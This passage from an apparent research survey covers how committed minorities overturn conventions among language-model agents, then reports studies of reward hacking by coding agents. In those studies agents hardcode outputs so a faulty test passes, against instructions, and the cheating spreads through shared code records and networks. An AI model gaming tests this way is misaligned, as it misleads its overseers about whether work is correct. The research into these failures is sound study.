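The measured rates may partly reflect the wording of the question. A model that reads "Do we add" literally should answer no if the word is already on the list, and the software counts that answer as a failure to accept a familiar word. The model might reasonably answer yes to a new word, and the software would then delete the rest of the list. The researchers acknowledge that other wordings could change both rates, but they did not test any.

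Agreement is absorbing in this game. Once every list contains only the same word, speakers can't say anything else, regardless of the temperature or how often listeners answer wrongly. Stochastic stability would apply only if speakers sometimes introduced words that are no longer on anyone's list.

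## Small groups that overturn an established practice

A group of language models that has agreed on a word may keep it for longer than their model stays in use. A few committed agents, which never change their choice, can end the agreement much sooner. Researchers add them to a population to find the critical mass, the smallest number of committed agents that overturns the convention. This number can be very different from the resistance, a similar measure that counts the mistakes needed to move a population from one convention to another, because an agent that makes a mistake usually corrects itself at its next turn and a committed agent never does.

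### Committed hunters

In a population of 100 hunters who all hunt stag, hare becomes the better choice once 40 of them hunt it. If the others always chose the best reply, it would take at least 40 committed hare hunters to switch them to hare, so the critical mass here equals the resistance. For a switch from all-hare to all-stag, both numbers are 60.

Under the logit rule, far fewer are enough. Committed hare hunters lower the average payoff from stag, so the other hunters err more often, which lowers it further. If a share *c* of a large crowd is committed to hare, the share *x* of stag hunters settles where

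*x* = (1 − *c*) ÷ [1 + exp(β(3 − 5*x*))].

At β = 2, this equation has no solution near all-stag once *c* exceeds about 9%, and the crowd slides to hare.

| Share of committed agents needed | Best replies only | Logit rule, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hare hunters, to overturn all-stag | 40% | 9% |
| Stag hunters, to overturn all-hare | 60% | 33% |

Even groups below the critical mass shorten the wait for a switch. Without committed agents, 100 hunters at β = 2 take about 180 million revisions each to go from all hunting stag to a majority hunting hare. With five committed hare hunters among the 100, the others take about 2,300 revisions each, and with ten they take 14.

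Changing the long-run prediction takes fewer committed agents than flipping a crowd at once. Suppose 20 of the 100 hunters always hunt stag. They replace the first 20 of the 60 mistakes needed to leave all-hare, which leaves 40, the same number needed to leave all-stag. The logit rule gives the same balance point, because the payoff lost on the way out of all-hare falls from 0.9*N* to 0.4*N*, matching the loss on the way out of all-stag. With slightly more than 20 committed stag hunters and little noise, the crowd spends most of its time hunting stag in the long run. But if it starts at all-hare, it still has to wait for about 40 mistakes to coincide.

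*Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (2017) makes the general point that fixing some agents' choices can change which state the logit rule selects. In the noisy model of *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012), committed groups of 1% and 5% of the population lengthened the average time the population held their opinion.

### Critical mass as a waiting time

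*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyses a naming game in which each agent holds word A, word B or both. Everyone starts with B except a committed share that always says A. When any agent can meet any other, the critical share is about 10%. The time until everyone says A grows exponentially with population size below that share, but only logarithmically above it.

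Agents in this game only say words they hold, so once B has disappeared it cannot return. Even a single committed agent would win eventually. The critical mass therefore affects only how long winning takes. The wait is short above it, but may be too long to matter below it.

Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents that adopt the choice they have recently seen most often among their neighbours. Committed agents could swap places with a neighbour. In many settings, the committed agents' choice always took over eventually, so the researchers predicted how long this took. More movement by the committed agents shortened the time more than any other factor.

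In *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for the logit rule. Suppose agents on a ring earn 1.5 for matching a neighbour on the better convention, 1 for matching on the worse one and nothing for a mismatch. An adversary can give some of the agents an extra neighbour that always plays the worse convention. If the adversary does not know the network and cannot move these extra neighbours, it has to reach more than half of the agents to lower the long-run payoff of a large ring. If it can move them in response to the agents' current choices, reaching any positive share of the agents is enough to reduce a large ring's long-run payoff to that of the worse convention.

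A cluster on the worse convention needs help only at its border. An agent with one neighbour on each convention earns 1.5 from the better and 1 from the worse. If the adversary adds another neighbour on the worse convention, the payoff from that convention rises to 2. Once the agent has switched, the adversary can move on to the next agent.

### Thresholds by model and direction

In their study of collective bias in naming games, Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents it takes to replace an established word. Every ordinary agent started with a record that contained only the established word, either Q or M, and the committed agents always said the other letter. A group counted as flipped when 95% of the last 3*N* interactions had succeeded. For three of the four models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

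| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

New groups of every model chose M more often than Q, and for three of the models M was also harder to overturn. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose new groups chose M in only 26 of 40 runs, overturning either letter took a small group of the same size. The figure for overturning Q in Llama 3.1 groups is zero because they abandon Q without outside pressure.

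Memory adds to the difference between a mistake and a committed agent. A word said once by mistake drops out of the partner's record after a few more interactions, while a committed agent repeats it at every meeting. Ashery and colleagues placed one agent committed to Q among 24 Llama 3 agents that had agreed on M. The group kept using M, but some agents' records briefly contained only successful agreements on Q.

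These thresholds are rough because each condition had only ten runs (three for Llama 3) and a single agent makes up 4% of a group of 24. Groups slightly smaller than the reported sizes might also have succeeded if the runs had continued past 30 rounds. Ashery and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on people, in which a committed minority of about 25% overturned a convention. The models' thresholds vary too widely around that figure for it to be a good estimate for any one model.

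### Adding and removing stubborn agents

If a population's response curve is known, its critical mass can be calculated in advance. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this for nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. The set-up was the same as in the earlier experiments with *k* and *z*. Most curves again had the tanh shape, but with *m* + *h* in place of *m*, the first opinion's lead, where *h* is the agents' own leaning towards that opinion. Stubborn agents, as the researchers call committed agents, add to the lead that the others see. The researchers derived the number of stubborn agents at which the established opinion stops being a resting point. For β = 2, their equations give these values:

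| Chance of picking the new opinion when the others are evenly split | Stubborn agents needed per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 40% | 28 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 60% | 11 |

A mild leaning therefore makes one direction of change more than twice as hard as the other.

De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents and later removed them. On a question about gender policy, 35 stubborn agents reversed the group's opinion, and it stayed reversed afterward. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, because the model's leaning was too strong for the other opinion to last without them.

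The researchers then changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The group switched at different points on the way out and on the way back, and both were close to the predicted points across models. But at each step the group had only 50 revisions, one per agent, to adjust before measurement began. A group that lags behind the changes will seem to need more stubborn agents to switch than it would if the changes were slower.

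If the model is biased the other way, the group would probably return to its first opinion in the long run, though a large group could take impractically long.

### Twelve models in one benchmark

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Committed groups made up between 10% and 40% of the population. In one run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents completely replaced a name that the whole group had adopted with their own after 162 interactions, or between 13 and 14 per agent. Bin Tareaf chose this run as an illustration, and the results across all models are more mixed.

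| Smallest tested share that overturned the name in at least half of runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| None up to 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |

Two other models never formed a convention that a committed group could overturn, and one was not included in this test. Bin Tareaf points out that none of the thresholds is within the 21–25% observed in people. For the two models at 20%, the gap means little, because five agents out of 24 is already 21%.

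How these groups reached agreement also affects what the thresholds mean. Six models agreed after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the rule could detect a convention. For the five whose full records Bin Tareaf kept, the first 20 interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. All agents saw the names in the same order, and the software recorded the first name whenever it could not read an answer.

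When each agent saw the names in its own random order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to settle on a name. They still settled on the same name as before, so their agents shared a preference for the name itself as well as a cue from its position. A committed group that promotes another name has to overcome that preference, so its critical mass partly measures how strongly the model favours the established name. Separating this preference from the effect of agreement requires testing each pair of names in both directions, as Ashery and colleagues did.

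### Change through an intermediate convention

With more than two options, a change of convention can happen in stages. In Young's three-option game, the path from convention 1 to convention 3 goes through convention 2. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that this can also happen in populations of language models. The critical mass depended on the established convention, its challenger and, in smaller populations, the number of agents. In rare cases, switching through a third convention required a smaller committed group than switching directly. A designer who has tested a convention against one rival therefore cannot assume that it will withstand others.

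The tree method adds up the resistances along a route, but a committed group can stay together and take one step after another, so for such a group the hardest step may matter more than the total.

### Cheating among coding agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents that write software follow the rules or cheat to pass a test, a choice that matters more in practice than whether a group says Q or M. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting agents in multi-round experiments once per round. About four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

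In each problem, one visible test expected a wrong value, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special code for the test inputs, but allowed them to stop and explain what was wrong. An honest agent either submitted code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value for that one input. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. In most experiments, software labelled code in this record as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

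Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept their code if it passed the tests they could see. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, and without it only 4 of 68 team agents did. The sentence reached every agent at once, so it worked like the shared faults that lead members of a crowd to make mistakes together.

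Once agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents per condition:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow this pattern. In all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

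Agents are more likely to cheat when more of their teammates cheat, just as they are more likely to use a name when more of the others use it. Cheating is still not a convention in the sense that a name is, because cheating code passes the test whatever the teammates do.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others, a quarter of the population, always submitted honest code, so there were in effect two committed groups.

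On the first of two problems, cheating still spread. When the honest group stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. For most agents, Vaid did not randomly assign which neighbours cheated, so part of this gap could have other causes. One possible cause is the honest code itself, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

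None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the task, and the figures for the first problem are not a general rate.

The honest group's actions mattered more than its presence. When its members posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams that saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating despite the warning.

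### The way back to honest work

Vaid did not measure how often agents that have cheated return to honest work. The share of time a population spends cheating in the long run depends on that rate as much as on the rate at which cheating spreads. The rising share of cheating in the networks reflects only the difference between how many agents started cheating and how many stopped. The planted cheater also stayed active throughout, so the networks could never become fully honest.

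The response curves allow a rough estimate of how common full cheating is in the long run, relative to full honesty, in a team of four. Suppose the agents revise one at a time, and each responds only to how many of the other three have an accepted cheat in the record. The ratio is then the product of the odds that an agent cheats after seeing zero, one, two and three accepted cheats. If the odds at two lie between those at one and three, full cheating is 60 to 150 times as common as full honesty for GPT-4.1. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the two are about equally common, because almost a third of its agents worked honestly even after seeing three accepted cheats. No GPT-5.6 Luna agent worked honestly after seeing three, so the data give no upper limit for its ratio.

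This estimate assumes that an agent's past does not affect its behavior, but another experiment suggests that it does. Agents solved one problem and then, in the same conversation, a second one with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem, 70% cheated in the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation, so restarting agents might return a team to honest work faster than waiting for them to change.

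Correcting the record helped less. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that statement. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

These agents were all seeing a cheat for the first time. To measure the return from cheating to honest work, an experimenter could start teams with a record full of accepted cheats and no planted cheater, let the agents revise for many rounds, and count how often agents that cheated in one round work honestly in the next.
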